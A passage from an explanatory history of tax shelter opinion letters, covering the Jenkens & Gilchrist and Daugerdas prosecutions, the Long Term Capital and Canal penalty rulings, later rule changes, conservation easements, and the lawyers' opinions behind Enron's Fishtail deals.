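The IRS responded in August 2000 with Notice 2000-44, *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis*. The notice's first example is BLIPS in outline, and its second is a pair of options like the pair above. The IRS stated that these losses, and losses from any similar arrangement that overstated the basis of a partnership interest, were not deductible. It relied mainly on the rule that a deductible loss must be "bona fide", which Johnson also used against BLIPS, and added that section 752 and several anti-abuse rules might defeat the claim too. It did not try to distinguish *Helmer*. It also warned that promoters could face penalties and that anyone who used a trust to hide the size of the gains and losses might be committing a crime.

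Daugerdas and his colleagues at Jenkens responded to the IRS notice by designing a new shelter instead of defending the option shelter, although lawyers are free to disagree with the view of the law that the IRS gives in a notice. The new Swaps shelter, in the Second Circuit's description, simply replaced the currency option with a swap. The IRS had objected to the artificial basis, not to options as such. The lawyers had made a similar switch in 1999, when they developed the Short Option shelter to replace the Short Sale shelter, which they feared pending legislation would end.

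The firm therefore kept issuing "more likely than not" letters after the notice, for Swaps and for a more complicated product called HOMER. In the table, the client numbers and losses are minimums from the 2009 indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorneys, BDO Seidman Accountants, and Bankers Charged*. The investment results are from the Second Circuit.

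| Shelter | Years sold | Clients | Tax losses | Result as an investment, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Sale | 1994–1999 | 290 | $2.6 billion | 1998 clients lost about $685,000 |
| Short Option | 1998–2000 | 550 | $3.9 billion | 4.6% to 37.6% chance of doubling a 1% stake |
| Swaps | 2001–2002 | 55 | $420 million | two of about 60 participants made a profit, one of them $1 |
| HOMER | 2001 | 36 | $400 million | negligible chance of profit |

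Sales fell sharply after the notice. It seems to have scared off most buyers, though it did not stop the opinion givers.

### How the firm came to hire Daugerdas

Daugerdas had begun selling shelters at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and continued at the Chicago law firm Altheimer and Gray. In 1998 he approached Jenkens and said he could bring in as much as $6 million a year, three former partners recalled in a press account that LawFuel reposted. No Jenkens lawyer earned the firm anything close to that by billing hours.

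Regan (2010), in *Taxes and Death*, a study of Jenkens's collapse, argued that competition alone is too broad an explanation for misconduct at law firms. He looked instead at the particular market a firm works in and how its people influence one another. John Flood, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2011, explained how this applied to Jenkens. The firm wanted to expand, especially into New York, but its profits per partner were too low to attract the best lawyers from other firms. Shelter work could raise profits quickly because the firm charged a percentage instead of an hourly rate, could sell the same work repeatedly, and could keep it partly hidden from outsiders.

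Some partners had doubts. Toby Gerber recalled telling a management meeting that there was no sense in taking on the work if it risked crossing the line. William Durbin, a board member who later became chairman, argued that Daugerdas would be profitable from the first day and would give the firm a Chicago office at no great risk. Jenkens had also just lost some tax lawyers, and Daugerdas was offering to bring several with him. The board approved the hire unanimously, though Durbin later said he wished he had been more courageous.

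Daugerdas generated $28 million in his first year, more than four times what he had promised, and Jenkens rose from 77th to 57th in the AmLaw 100, a ranking of large American law firms. If an ordinary partner billed 2,000 hours a year at $300 an hour, or $600,000, the firm would have needed about 47 such partners to match him.

He had also negotiated terms under which his pay depended on the revenue he generated, not on the firm's results, and he would not necessarily follow firm policies. The Second Circuit found that Jenkens paid him from an account that held only the Chicago office's receipts. His income from 1999 to 2001 was over $79 million. Flood describes him as in effect a solo practitioner in an office that management did not control. Each additional letter raised his pay, and the other partners gained from the higher profits without having to look closely at what he was selling.

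*Confidence Games* (Rostain and Regan 2014), a history of the shelter industry, gives wider causes. Anti-tax politicians had put the IRS on the defensive, competition among professional firms had increased, tax advisers had relaxed their norms against aggressive advice, and new financial instruments made shelters harder to detect. But every large firm faced these conditions, so they can't explain why Jenkens hired Daugerdas. Its modest profits and plans to grow probably explain more.

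### Who checked the opinions

Jenkens knew the practice was risky. As a check, it gave Michael Cook, a respected tax partner, final approval over Daugerdas's opinions, according to Townsend's account of Regan's study.

At trial in 2011, Daugerdas's lawyer made this review part of the defence. He told the jury that Cook and other tax specialists at the firm had worked on the opinions and signed off on them. He added that the law firm Baker and McKenzie had approved a draft HOMER letter for one client, and that White and Case had examined HOMER for Deutsche Bank. He argued that these people could not all be criminals and that none of them had told Daugerdas to stop.

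The jury convicted anyway, without hearing from the reviewers. Townsend finds the result awkward for the government because, if the shelters were so bad that selling them was a crime, many able lawyers who reviewed them did not recognize this, and prosecutors charged none of those lawyers.

One possible explanation is that the reviewers checked the legal analysis but not the assumed facts. The defence lawyer came close to saying this when he told the jury that the Baker and McKenzie lawyers had seen nothing obviously untrue in the draft letter's statements.

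John Beery, an associate who worked for Daugerdas, told him that a problem in carrying out the HOMER shelter would prevent any client from profiting from it. Daugerdas went ahead, and in some of his letters he wrote that the transactions had a reasonable possibility of profit. The Second Circuit called that statement false.

### Invented motives and altered dates

The Jenkens letters often overstated the odds of winning and misstated the facts. Paralegals and lawyers on Daugerdas's team produced them, and Daugerdas often reviewed and signed them. The team wrote that the client understood the transactions and had entered into them for business reasons apart from tax. Several clients testified that they had never told the firm this, that they knew little or nothing about the trades, and that they only wanted to pay less tax. KPMG, by contrast, had made its clients sign the false statement themselves.

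Daugerdas admitted to one client, Matthew Coleman, that the Swaps shelter was "highly unlikely" to make money and would do so only "if all the moons were lined up". He also advised Coleman to focus on the profit motive if the IRS ever audited him, which Coleman took as advice to stretch the truth. A government expert put the chance of profit at 1% for Coleman and his business partner Greg Blair and at 3% for another client, Michael Toporek. Daugerdas argued that the law was unclear on whether to count advisers' fees when judging a shelter's profitability. That was true, but the expert had not counted the fees.

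The altered dates are harder to explain away. Coleman and Blair wanted ordinary losses for 2001, which can offset ordinary income such as a salary, rather than capital losses, which mostly offset capital gains. In February 2002 Jenkens lawyers realised that a sale of Cisco shares the previous December had produced the wrong kind of loss. They faxed the broker at Deutsche Bank, David Parse, an undated letter asking him to reverse the sale, with instructions for new trades dated 24 and 28 December 2001. The bank carried these out, and the clients used the resulting account statements for their 2001 tax returns.

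Toporek wanted $1.3 million of ordinary losses and $700,000 of capital losses, but Jenkens had mistakenly ordered the reverse. In April 2002 Beery asked Parse to make several corrective trades and date them 28 December 2001. Toporek's tax preparer had already prepared returns from the original opinion letter. Daugerdas sent her a revised letter that included the backdated trades and asked for the original back.

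A transaction can legitimately be recorded "as of" an earlier date, for example when it happened then and the paperwork came later. These trades had not happened in 2001, so the second letter was false under even the most generous reading of *Helmer* or the economic substance doctrine.

### Letters for insiders

The indictment alleged that Jenkens gave free opinion letters to Parse and another Deutsche Bank employee, Raymond Craig Brubaker, for their personal shelters, and sold letters at a discount to other bank staff. At Brown and Wood's prices, these were valuable gifts to people who could influence whether clients bought more.

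Daugerdas used the shelters every year from 1993 to 2001. He paid $7,315 in federal income tax on more than $26 million of income between 1993 and 1998, and nothing on $79 million from 1999 to 2001. Without the shelters he would have owed over $32 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Attorney Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He may have believed the shelters were valid, since few people would knowingly run up a tax debt of that size. It is equally possible that he expected the IRS never to examine his returns. The jury at his second trial acquitted him of evading his own taxes.

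### The end of the firm

The IRS began to pursue shelter buyers soon after Jenkens hired Daugerdas, and buyers sued the firm. In 2004 a court ordered the firm to disclose its clients' names. Many lawyers left, taking their revenue with them. Jenkens had 605 lawyers in 2001 and 208 at the end of February 2007, according to figures it gave the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2007).

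On 26 March 2007 prosecutors agreed not to charge Jenkens and Gilchrist, which was already closing. In return, the firm had to cooperate fully, preserve its records and settle with the IRS. The agreement did not protect the people who had worked there. Because of the settlement and the firm's finances, prosecutors did not ask for a fine or restitution.

The $76 million settlement covered the firm's promotion of abusive shelters and its failure to register them and to keep and hand over lists of investors. As in Ritchie's calculation at KPMG, the fees exceeded the penalty. Daugerdas personally earned roughly $95 million from the scheme, so the penalty alone would not have made the shelters unprofitable for the people who sold them. The lawsuits and the departure of nearly 400 lawyers did the firm far more damage.

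In a statement attached to the agreement, Jenkens accepted that some of its lawyers had sold "fraudulent tax shelters, with fraudulent tax opinions". It said the people responsible for overseeing the Chicago practice had placed "unwarranted trust" in the lawyers who ran it and had failed to control them. It also admitted that it had publicly defended the opinions at first and that this had made it harder for the IRS to collect the tax.

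The IRS estimated that 1,400 investors would owe interest and penalties despite their opinion letters. According to a review in Legal Business' *Snake Hall*, Rostain and Regan conclude that firms in the shelter industry defrauded their own clients as well as the government.

### The trials

Prosecutors indicted seven people in 2009. According to the ABA Journal's *Three Ex-Jenkens Partners Indicted for Work on Questionable Tax Shelters*, Daugerdas's spokeswoman replied that his advice was well within the tax law of the time. In May 2011 a jury found Daugerdas and three others guilty. The judge later ordered new trials for three of the four because a juror, a suspended lawyer, had lied to get onto the jury. The judge denied Parse a new trial on the ground that his lawyers had known about the lies and kept quiet. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, according to the ABA Journal's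 *2nd Circuit*.

| Defendant | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Daugerdas | Jenkens lawyer | 2011 conviction set aside; convicted again in 2013; 15 years in prison |
| Donna Guerin | Jenkens lawyer | 2011 conviction set aside; pleaded guilty in 2012; eight years in prison |
| Erwin Mayer | Jenkens lawyer | pleaded guilty; testified about the backdating |
| Denis Field | former chief executive of BDO Seidman | 2011 conviction set aside; acquitted at the second trial |
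| Robert Greisman | BDO Seidman partner | pleaded guilty |
| David Parse | Deutsche Bank broker | 2011 conviction overturned in 2015; deferred prosecution agreement |
| Raymond Craig Brubaker | Deutsche Bank employee | acquitted in 2011 |

At the second trial, in 2013, the jury convicted Daugerdas on seven counts: conspiracy, obstructing the IRS, mail fraud and four counts of tax evasion by clients. Those four counts all concerned Coleman, Blair and Toporek, whose trades his team had backdated. The jury acquitted him on nine counts, including the other six for client tax evasion. Two jurors later told his lawyers that they thought he was guilty only of the backdating.

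The Second Circuit held that the jury could also have convicted Daugerdas for knowingly selling shelters without economic substance, so the verdict does not clear the opinions. The judge considered the jurors' interviews and saw no reason for a shorter sentence. Still, the pattern of the counts suggests that a false date is much easier to prove beyond reasonable doubt than a dishonest "more likely than not" opinion. If Jenkens had filled in its forms correctly in December 2001, Daugerdas might have avoided conviction on those four counts too.

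In 2014 the judge sentenced Daugerdas to 15 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $165 million and pay $371 million in restitution. President Biden commuted the prison term on 12 December 2024, after Daugerdas had served about nine years, the last part in home confinement. Federal Tax Crimes' *Paul Daugerdas' 15 Year Sentence is Commuted* (2024) explains that a commutation shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction and the restitution in place.

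## What courts and later tax rules made of the letters

The jury in the Daugerdas case decided whether the people who sold opinion letters had committed crimes. In a civil penalty case, the judge asks whether the client was entitled to rely on the letter. Judge Janet Arterton in 2004 and Judge Diane Kroupa in 2010 examined this question closely, and both ruled that the letters did not protect the clients from penalties. Those letters were at the "should" level, a step above the "more likely than not" letters that KPMG and Jenkens sold.

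### Long Term's hundredfold basis

Long-Term Capital Management ("Long Term") was a Connecticut hedge fund, famous for needing a $3.65 billion rescue in 1998. Its principals included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in 1997. Scholes, who had co-written a book on tax planning, took charge of the transaction. Arterton's judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Long Term Capital Holdings v. United States of America* (2004), describes these steps:

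1. A company called OTC, which paid no US tax, leased computers and trucks and immediately leased them on. It collected most of the rent in advance.
2. OTC exchanged the cash and its lease positions for preferred shares in American companies. It got about $1 million of shares for every $100 million it gave up, presumably because whoever took the cash also took on the rent that OTC owed. OTC treated the exchange as tax-free and claimed that the shares had a basis of $100 million.
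3. In 1996 OTC put shares worth about $4 million, with a claimed basis of $400 million, into a Long Term partnership. It also bought options to sell its stake to Long Term in October 1997.
4. OTC used the options and left, and Long Term took over its tax position.
5. Long Term sold some of the shares for $1,078,400 and claimed a loss of $106,058,228.

Long Term bought letters from two law firms. Shearman & Sterling, which had already worked on the leasing deals, wrote five nearly identical letters on OTC's tax basis for $100,000 each. Long Term hired the firm only after the firm gave an assurance that it could reach a "should" opinion. King & Spalding addressed the tax consequences after the shares entered the partnership. It charged hourly rates plus a premium, payable if the deal closed and the firm issued an opinion.

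Arterton compared what Long Term could expect to earn from OTC's investment with what it was prepared to spend:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest on loans to OTC | $787,883 |
| Price of the options | $121,000 |
| Management and performance fees | $1,050,750 |
| **Expected income** | **$1,959,633** |
| Shearman & Sterling | about $513,000 |
| King & Spalding, including a $400,000 premium | about $526,000 |
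| "Consulting" fee to the bank that brought the deal | $1,200,000 |
| Payment to the lawyer who had the idea | $1,250,000 |
| **Main costs** | **about $3,489,000** |

Scholes also received several million dollars for his work on the deal. The two firms' bills alone came to more than half of the expected income. Mark Kuller, who co-wrote the King & Spalding letter, testified that the letters were optional because nobody else in the deal had required them. Arterton counted the letters as costs because Long Term would not have gone ahead without them. Paying so much for protection made it harder for Long Term to show that the transaction had any purpose besides tax.

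### Why the King & Spalding letter failed

Judge Arterton didn't rule on the Shearman & Sterling letters because Long Term needed both firms' advice to be adequate, and King & Spalding's was not.

King & Spalding's signed letter, dated 27 January 1999, came too late, because Long Term had filed its return on 15 April 1998. The only record Long Term could produce from before the filing was a note that its in-house tax counsel, Larry Noe, wrote the day before. Noe recorded that Kuller had orally promised a "should" opinion, and he copied much of the wording of the penalty regulation. But the note dealt only with who could claim the loss and did not mention the firm's view on whether a loss existed.

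In *Taxpayer Civil Penalty Protection*, Prescott (2011) finds it unlikely that Long Term would have gone ahead without real assurances from a firm so closely involved in the planning. That is probably true, but unwritten assurances are of little use to a court that has to judge their basis.

The letter also assumed the main points in dispute. It stated that Long Term had "instructed" the firm to assume a business purpose and a reasonable expectation of profit. Kuller testified that he had checked the profit in his head and discussed it with Noe at length. Arterton did not believe that he had done so before the return was filed, partly because of the letter's wording. The letter assumed that Long Term had expected a profit and made one, "excluding the litigation settlement payment" to the lawyer who had the idea. The firm would not have needed that exception unless it knew that the payment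 wiped out the profit.

Another assumption, that Long Term had never expected to pay this man more than his hourly fees, was wrong. Noe had promised him fair compensation before OTC made its first contribution, and Long Term was drawn into a dispute over the fee months before it bought OTC out.

Arterton's third reason was the quality of the legal analysis. The letter cited no decisions of the Second Circuit, the appeals court for Connecticut, although several were directly relevant. Prescott objects that Long Term could have sued in a different federal court, where Second Circuit decisions would not have been binding. He also points out that the regulations require a client to make sure the adviser has the right facts, not to check the adviser's legal work. People hire tax lawyers because they can't judge the law themselves, so this criticism is fair. On appeal in 2005, the Second Circuit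 upheld the penalties but moved this point to a footnote, where it explained that the thin analysis mattered because it showed how heavily the advice relied on the assumptions Long Term had asked for.

Finally, Long Term did not behave like a client acting in good faith. It reported the $106 million loss as "Net Unrealized Gains", which Arterton took as an attempt to avoid an audit. Prescott wonders what more a taxpayer could do, since two major accounting firms had approved the label. But Long Term had sold the shares at a loss, so the amount was neither unrealized nor a gain.

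The principals also showed little sign of having used the letters to learn about the law. Merton never read them and did not know their assumptions. Another principal, Eric Rosenfeld, wrongly believed that King & Spalding had delivered a written opinion at the time of the deal. The principals did discuss that "should" letters would protect them from penalties.

Arterton upheld a penalty of 40% of the unpaid tax for grossly overstating the basis, and the ordinary 20% penalty as an alternative. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Eileen J. O'Connor, Assistant Attorney General* (2004), issued the same day, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that "unreasonable legal opinions" would not protect investors.

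### Canal and the $800,000 letter

Chesapeake Corporation, later renamed Canal, had more conventional motives. It wanted to leave the tissue paper business, and Georgia-Pacific, a larger paper company, wanted to buy its tissue subsidiary, WISCO. An ordinary sale would have produced a large taxable gain, so the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which also audited Chesapeake, came up with an alternative.

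In 1999 WISCO put its business into a partnership with Georgia-Pacific. The partnership borrowed $755.2 million and gave the money to WISCO. *A Disguised Sale* (Martin 2010) puts this at 97% of the value of what WISCO had contributed. WISCO kept a 5% stake.

US tax law presumes that a partner who contributes assets and receives cash within two years has sold them. An exception applies if the partnership borrowed the cash and the partner would ultimately have to repay the loan, because the partner has then, in effect, borrowed the money itself. Georgia-Pacific guaranteed the loan, and the tax claim depended on WISCO's promise to reimburse Georgia-Pacific if it ever had to pay. But the U.S. Tax Court's *Canal Corp. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2010) lists WISCO's only assets after the deal as its 5% stake, a loan to its parent and a corporate jet. A Chesapeake executive told credit rating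 agencies that the company's only real risk was tax. Kroupa found that the promise was a façade and that WISCO had sold its business in 1999.

PwC had agreed to write a "should" letter for a flat fee of $800,000, and the deal could not close without it. The partner who wrote it had helped design the partnership and the promise to reimburse. The Tax Adviser's *Accuracy-Related Penalty Applied Despite Reliance on Adviser* (2010) explains that he assumed the promise would be effective without considering whether it had any substance. He had no direct authority for some key steps in his argument. At trial the company could produce only a draft, which Kroupa described as "littered with typographical errors, disorganized and incomplete". She doubted that anyone could reasonably give a firm's highest level of opinion on such reasoning.

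She also held that Chesapeake had not relied on the letter in good faith, because the partner was judging a transaction he had designed and the firm stood to collect a large fee at closing. She wrote that the letter looked "more like a quid pro quo arrangement than a true tax advisory opinion", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy. Chesapeake owed $183.5 million in tax for 1999 and a 20% penalty of $36.7 million.

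Kroupa compared the letter to an insurance policy. The fee was about 2.2% of the penalty, so the letter was worth buying if there was a one-in-forty chance that it would prevent the penalty. But an insurer pays when the loss occurs, and neither judgment made the opinion givers pay anything, because a tax case is between the government and the taxpayer.

Chesapeake's penalty seems harsher than Long Term's. Chesapeake disclosed the transaction on its 1999 return, was leaving a real business, and reported the full $524 million gain in 2001, when Georgia-Pacific bought out its stake. So the dispute was mostly about a two-year delay in reporting the gain.

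### The tests in the two judgments

Arterton and Kroupa looked at much the same features of the letters, but gave them different weight.

| Question | Long Term | Canal |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the deal? | King & Spalding advised from the start, which the judge did not hold against the client | the PwC partner helped to design it, which counted heavily against the client |
| What did the fee depend on? | the premium depended on closing and on an opinion | the whole fee depended on a "should" opinion |
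| Did the adviser check the facts? | no record of a check on expected profit | the partner assumed the promise would work |
| Did the client really rely on the letter? | it arrived nine months after the tax return | the deal depended on it, but only a draft reached the court |

Tax advisers mostly objected to what Kroupa wrote about the fee. *Deconstructing Canal Corp. v. Commissioner*, from the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, argues that fixed and contingent fees are common in ordinary deals, and that every adviser has some conflict of interest because the client pays them. It suggests a narrower reading, in which the fee matters only when the adviser promoted an abusive transaction, but concedes that Kroupa did not limit her ruling this way.

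The objection is right about fixed fees, because an adviser who receives $800,000 whatever the answer has less to lose by refusing than one who hopes to bill more hours on a deal that goes ahead. A fee that the adviser earns only by giving a "should" opinion is much worse. Alvarez & Marsal's *Which Hat Is Your Auditor Wearing?* (2010) notes that PwC had such a fee, and warns that advice from the firm that planned a deal may now give no protection against penalties. Alvarez & Marsal competes with the big audit firms for tax work, so it had a reason to read the ruling broadly.

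It is harder to decide what to do about advisers who design the deal. Long Term wanted King & Spalding involved from the outset so that its lawyers would know all the facts. An outsider who arrives at the end is more independent but depends on what the client chooses to hand over, and might well have made the same assumptions.

### How the rules changed

In October 2004, two months after the Long Term judgment, Congress passed the American Jobs Creation Act. Taxpayers were already supposed to report using transactions on the IRS's list of those it considered abusive, but there was no specific penalty for failing to do so. The Act added one, along with a separate penalty for understating tax through a listed transaction or certain other reportable ones. The second penalty's rate is 20% if the taxpayer has disclosed the transaction and 30% if not, and a taxpayer who has not disclosed it can't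 use an opinion letter as a defence.

Even with disclosure, the Act bars a client from relying on an adviser who helped to organise or sell the transaction and earned fees from it, or whose fee depended on the tax benefits. This would have ruled out KPMG's letters for BLIPS, and also Brown and Wood's if, as the emails suggest, it was sharing in the profits. Congress had thus written much of Kroupa's reasoning into law six years before her judgment, although only for reportable transactions. Canal's deal was too old for the Act to apply.

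The penalties for promoters rose too. An adviser who fails to report a listed transaction owes $200,000 or half of the income from it, whichever is greater, and the share rises to 75% if the failure was intentional. If OPIS had been a listed transaction, intentionally failing to report the average deal in Ritchie's memo would have cost KPMG $270,000 instead of at most $31,000, and the firm would still have kept $90,000 of its fee.

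In December 2004, the Treasury issued new standards for opinion letters in Circular 230, effective June 2005. Lawyers writing opinions covered by the standards had to make reasonable efforts to find the facts, apply the law to them and address every significant tax issue. They could no longer simply assume that a transaction had a business purpose or would be profitable before tax. The BLIPS letters and the King & Spalding letter had both relied on such assumptions.

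These standards had a large loophole. An adviser could avoid many of the requirements by stating prominently that the client could not use the advice for protection against penalties. Nervous firms soon added this warning to almost everything they wrote, including routine emails. Even Alvarez & Marsal's newsletter about Canal ends with one.

The Treasury withdrew the detailed standards in June 2014 after concluding that they were costly and that the warnings confused clients. It replaced them with a shorter rule for all written tax advice. The new rule still requires reasonable assumptions and reasonable efforts to establish the facts, and it forbids advisers to consider the chance of an audit. But it does not explicitly ban assuming a business purpose, so more now depends on what a lawyer considers reasonable.

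### The 2010 statute

In March 2010, Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code as part of a law on health care funding. Where the doctrine is relevant, the taxpayer must now show both a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax and a real change in economic position. If either is missing, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. There is no exception for reasonable cause and good faith, so an opinion letter cannot remove the penalty.

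The company in the earlier example claims an artificial $10 million loss to save $3.5 million. If it hides the transaction and loses three years later, it now owes a $1.4 million penalty on top of $682,500 in after-tax interest, with or without a letter. At a 20% chance of defeat, the expected cost is $416,500, still far below the expected gain of $2.8 million. Ignoring fees, the shelter has a positive expected return until the chance of defeat reaches about 63%. The letter no longer protects the company from the penalty under the statute, but a company that expects to escape notice may still find the shelter worth trying.

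The meaning of "where the doctrine is relevant" was open to dispute. In November 2025, the U.S. Tax Court held in *Patel v. Commissioner* (*United States Tax Court Reports*) that judges must decide separately whether the doctrine is relevant. All 17 other regular judges joined the opinion. A lawyer's advice on whether the doctrine applies is therefore still useful, but if the advice is wrong, the client still pays the penalty.

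The taxpayer in that case, Texas eye surgeon Sunil Patel, had set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the insurers could elect not to pay tax on that income if it stayed under a yearly limit. The businesses paid just over $4.5 million in premiums over four years, yet kept buying commercial cover for many of the same risks at $68,000 to $106,000 a year. An actuary was supposed to set the premiums independently, but he changed them on request. The court found the doctrine relevant and upheld the penalties, including the increased rate.

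### Conservation easements

The actuary's role in *Patel* suggests that the market may have moved partly from legal conclusions to numbers. A tax shelter needs someone respectable to supply its weakest element. In BLIPS this was a legal conclusion, while in syndicated conservation easements, which flourished in the 2010s, it was an appraiser's valuation.

A conservation easement permanently restricts development of a piece of land. An owner who donates one to a land trust can deduct the fall in the land's value as a charitable gift. Promoters marketed this deduction to investors by putting land into a partnership and selling shares in it shortly before the gift. Suppose investors pay $1.2 million for a partnership whose land cost $1 million. An appraiser decides the land could have held a resort and values the lost right to build it at $5 million. At a 37% tax rate, a $5 million deduction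 saves the investors $1.85 million in tax.

Promoters commonly supplied an opinion letter as well. A typical letter addressed whether the donation met the legal requirements and assumed the appraised value was correct. Even the 2004 standards, which barred lawyers from making their own assumptions about an important valuation, let them rely on an appraisal unless they had reason to distrust it. The 2010 statute was also poorly suited to these cases, because Congress deliberately rewards people for giving away development rights, and a gift is not supposed to make a profit before tax.

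Professional advice could still help a taxpayer avoid penalties for legal errors. Freeman Law's *The Tax Court in Brief November 29* (2021) reports that a partnership called Plateau escaped a penalty on part of its unpaid tax because it had reasonably relied on deeds drafted by the land trust's experienced lawyer. The lawyer did not represent Plateau, but no court had yet ruled on the disputed clause when Plateau filed its return. Advice did not excuse the inflated appraisal, because since 2006 a taxpayer who grossly overvalues a charitable gift has had no good-faith defence against the 40% penalty.

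In September 2023 a jury in Atlanta convicted two promoters, Jack Fisher and James Sinnott, over easement shelters that generated more than $1.3 billion in deductions. Fisher received 25 years in prison and Sinnott 23, both longer than Daugerdas's sentence. The evidence included backdated documents for investors who joined after the tax year ended, much as in the Jenkens case.

Without a count of opinion letters before and after 2004, nobody can say how much the market shrank. It probably shrank for BLIPS-style letters, which now cost the client as much as before but protect against much less. But easement promoters still found buyers after Congress removed the good-faith defence for the largest overvaluations, so penalty protection can't have been the only attraction. Some buyers may have misunderstood what the letter covered, and others may have taken it as a sign that the scheme was respectable.

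In December 2016, the IRS issued a notice adding syndicated easements to its list of abusive transactions. The Tax Court set the notice aside in 2022 because the agency had not invited public comment first, and the Treasury had to list the easements again through a formal regulation in 2024. Congress also changed the law so that, since the end of 2022, a partnership generally gets no deduction if it claims a gift worth more than two and a half times what its partners have invested in the property. The investors in the example, who claim five times the cost of their land, would lose the whole $5 million deduction regardless of what their appraiser and lawyer had signed.

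## Vinson and Elkins and the opinions behind Enron's deals

KPMG and Jenkens sold letters that clients could show to the IRS. Enron, a Houston energy trader, needed letters mainly to satisfy its own auditor, Arthur Andersen. Enron was the seventh-largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron's accounts for 2000 showed $10.2 billion of debt. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) put the real figure at $22.1 billion and traced 96% of that year's reported net income to six accounting techniques. Batson was investigating Enron's special-purpose entities, which are companies or trusts set up for a particular transaction. Enron could generally leave such an entity off its accounts if an outside investor supplied at least 3% of the capital and stood to lose it.

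Vinson and Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, worked on about 66 of these deals from 1997 on. Andrews and Kurth, another Texas firm, became Enron's usual choice for transfers under SFAS 140 and its predecessor, SFAS 125. Batson lists what Enron paid them:

| Fees, $ million | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson and Elkins, all work | 18.6 | 26.6 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 162.2 |
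| Andrews and Kurth, SFAS 140 transfers | 1.0 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 29.1 |

### A $200 million loan booked as a sale

In late 2000 Enron wanted to report a profit on its new business of trading pulp and paper contracts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Fishtail, Bacchus, Sundance, and Slapshot* (2003) reconstructs what it did:

1. On 19 December Enron put the business into a joint venture called Fishtail. An affiliate of Chase bank valued it at $200 million, although its main asset, a book of trading contracts, stood in Enron's accounts at about $85 million. The other partner contributed $8 million in cash from LJM2, a fund run by Enron's own finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and a promise of $42 million from Chase that Chase never had to honour.
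2. A week later Enron sold nearly all its economic interest in Fishtail for $200 million to the Caymus Trust, a special-purpose entity that Enron had set up.
3. Citigroup lent the trust $194 million. Another bank, FleetBoston, put in the remaining $6 million, exactly 3%, and passed the risk on to Citigroup.
4. Enron signed a "total return swap" with Citigroup. Enron would make up any fall in Fishtail's value that left the loan short, and would keep any gain.
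5. In June 2001 Enron put $208 million in cash into a second joint venture, Sundance, which used it to buy the Fishtail interest from the trust. The trust then repaid Citigroup.

Andersen accepted Enron's promise to cover the $194 million loan. It told Enron not to cover the other $6 million as well, because then the buyer would bear no risk and there would be no sale. But Fastow had already given Citigroup his word. An internal Citigroup form recorded the support for the $6 million as "verbal guarantees" of 100%. The Citigroup official who had met Fastow denied that this was a guarantee, but he agreed that Fastow had promised to take all steps necessary to protect the bank from a loss. The Senate investigators concluded that Enron should have reported a loan:

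| Effect on Enron's 2000 accounts | As reported | As a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | $200 million | none |
| Cash flow from financing | none | $200 million |
| Profit | $112 million | none |
| New debt | none | $200 million |

The $112 million was more than 11% of Enron's net income for the year. Citigroup earned about $6 million on the December deal.

Enron needed lawyers at the second step because the transfer had to pass the isolation test in SFAS 140, and Andersen wanted a legal opinion before it would let Enron book a sale. The ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat* quotes Batson's view that lawyers' willingness to give these letters was "crucial" to completing the transfers. A lawyer who read only the signed documents would not have known about Fastow's promise.

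### True sale and true issuance

Vinson and Elkins sometimes gave Andersen a true issuance opinion when the accounting rule called for a true sale opinion. Suppose Enron moves shares in a power plant, worth $100 million, into a new company, which then issues an ownership interest in itself to a trust. The trust pays with $100 million borrowed from a bank. A true sale opinion covers Enron's transfer of the shares to the company. A true issuance opinion, broadly, covers only the later step and concludes that the company really issued the interest to the trust. That conclusion can be correct even if a bankruptcy court would return the shares to Enron's creditors.

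Batson thought the substitution mattered because he found evidence that Vinson and Elkins understood that its true issuance letters left out the critical issues under SFAS 140, that Andersen was using them to support Enron's accounts anyway, and that the deals contributed significantly to Enron's earnings. The weakness in the BLIPS opinions lay in the facts that the opinion givers assumed, whereas a true issuance letter could be accurate throughout and still not address the issues that mattered for Enron's accounting.

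Andersen deserves much of the blame for this, because its auditors had the letters and were supposed to know what the accounting standard required.

After Enron went bankrupt, Batson concluded that many of its transfers were open, to varying degrees, to legal challenges that could return assets worth $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion to the bankrupt companies.

### The sale that Vinson and Elkins first refused to approve

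After the December deal, Enron still held a "Class A" interest in Fishtail, which carried control of the business but only 0.1% of its economic value. In June 2001, Citigroup bought this interest for $20 million and immediately contributed it to Sundance. At the $200 million valuation, 0.1% of the business was worth $200,000, so Citigroup ostensibly paid almost the whole price for control.

Vinson and Elkins at first declined to call the deal a true sale, because Citigroup had immediately passed the interest on to Sundance and so bore none of the risk. Citigroup then signed a contract that let Sundance sell the interest back to it within a certain period. This returned the risk to Citigroup, at least on paper. Vinson and Elkins then issued a "last minute true sale opinion", and Enron booked the $20 million.

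But the Sundance partnership agreement, which Vinson and Elkins had helped draft, allowed Citigroup to dissolve the partnership before it lost anything. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the firm knew, or should have known, that this removed the risk again. Three days before the closing, a Citigroup employee had written that the bank would "blow the deal up" if the new contract exposed it to a loss. Citigroup dissolved the partnership two days before Enron's bankruptcy and recovered the full $20 million.

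The firm's first answer was good because it was based on who would bear a loss. Enron and Citigroup responded to the objection much as KPMG had responded to Mark Watson's doubts about BLIPS, by adding a document that did not change the economics of the deal.

### Andrews and Kurth and the planned buy-backs

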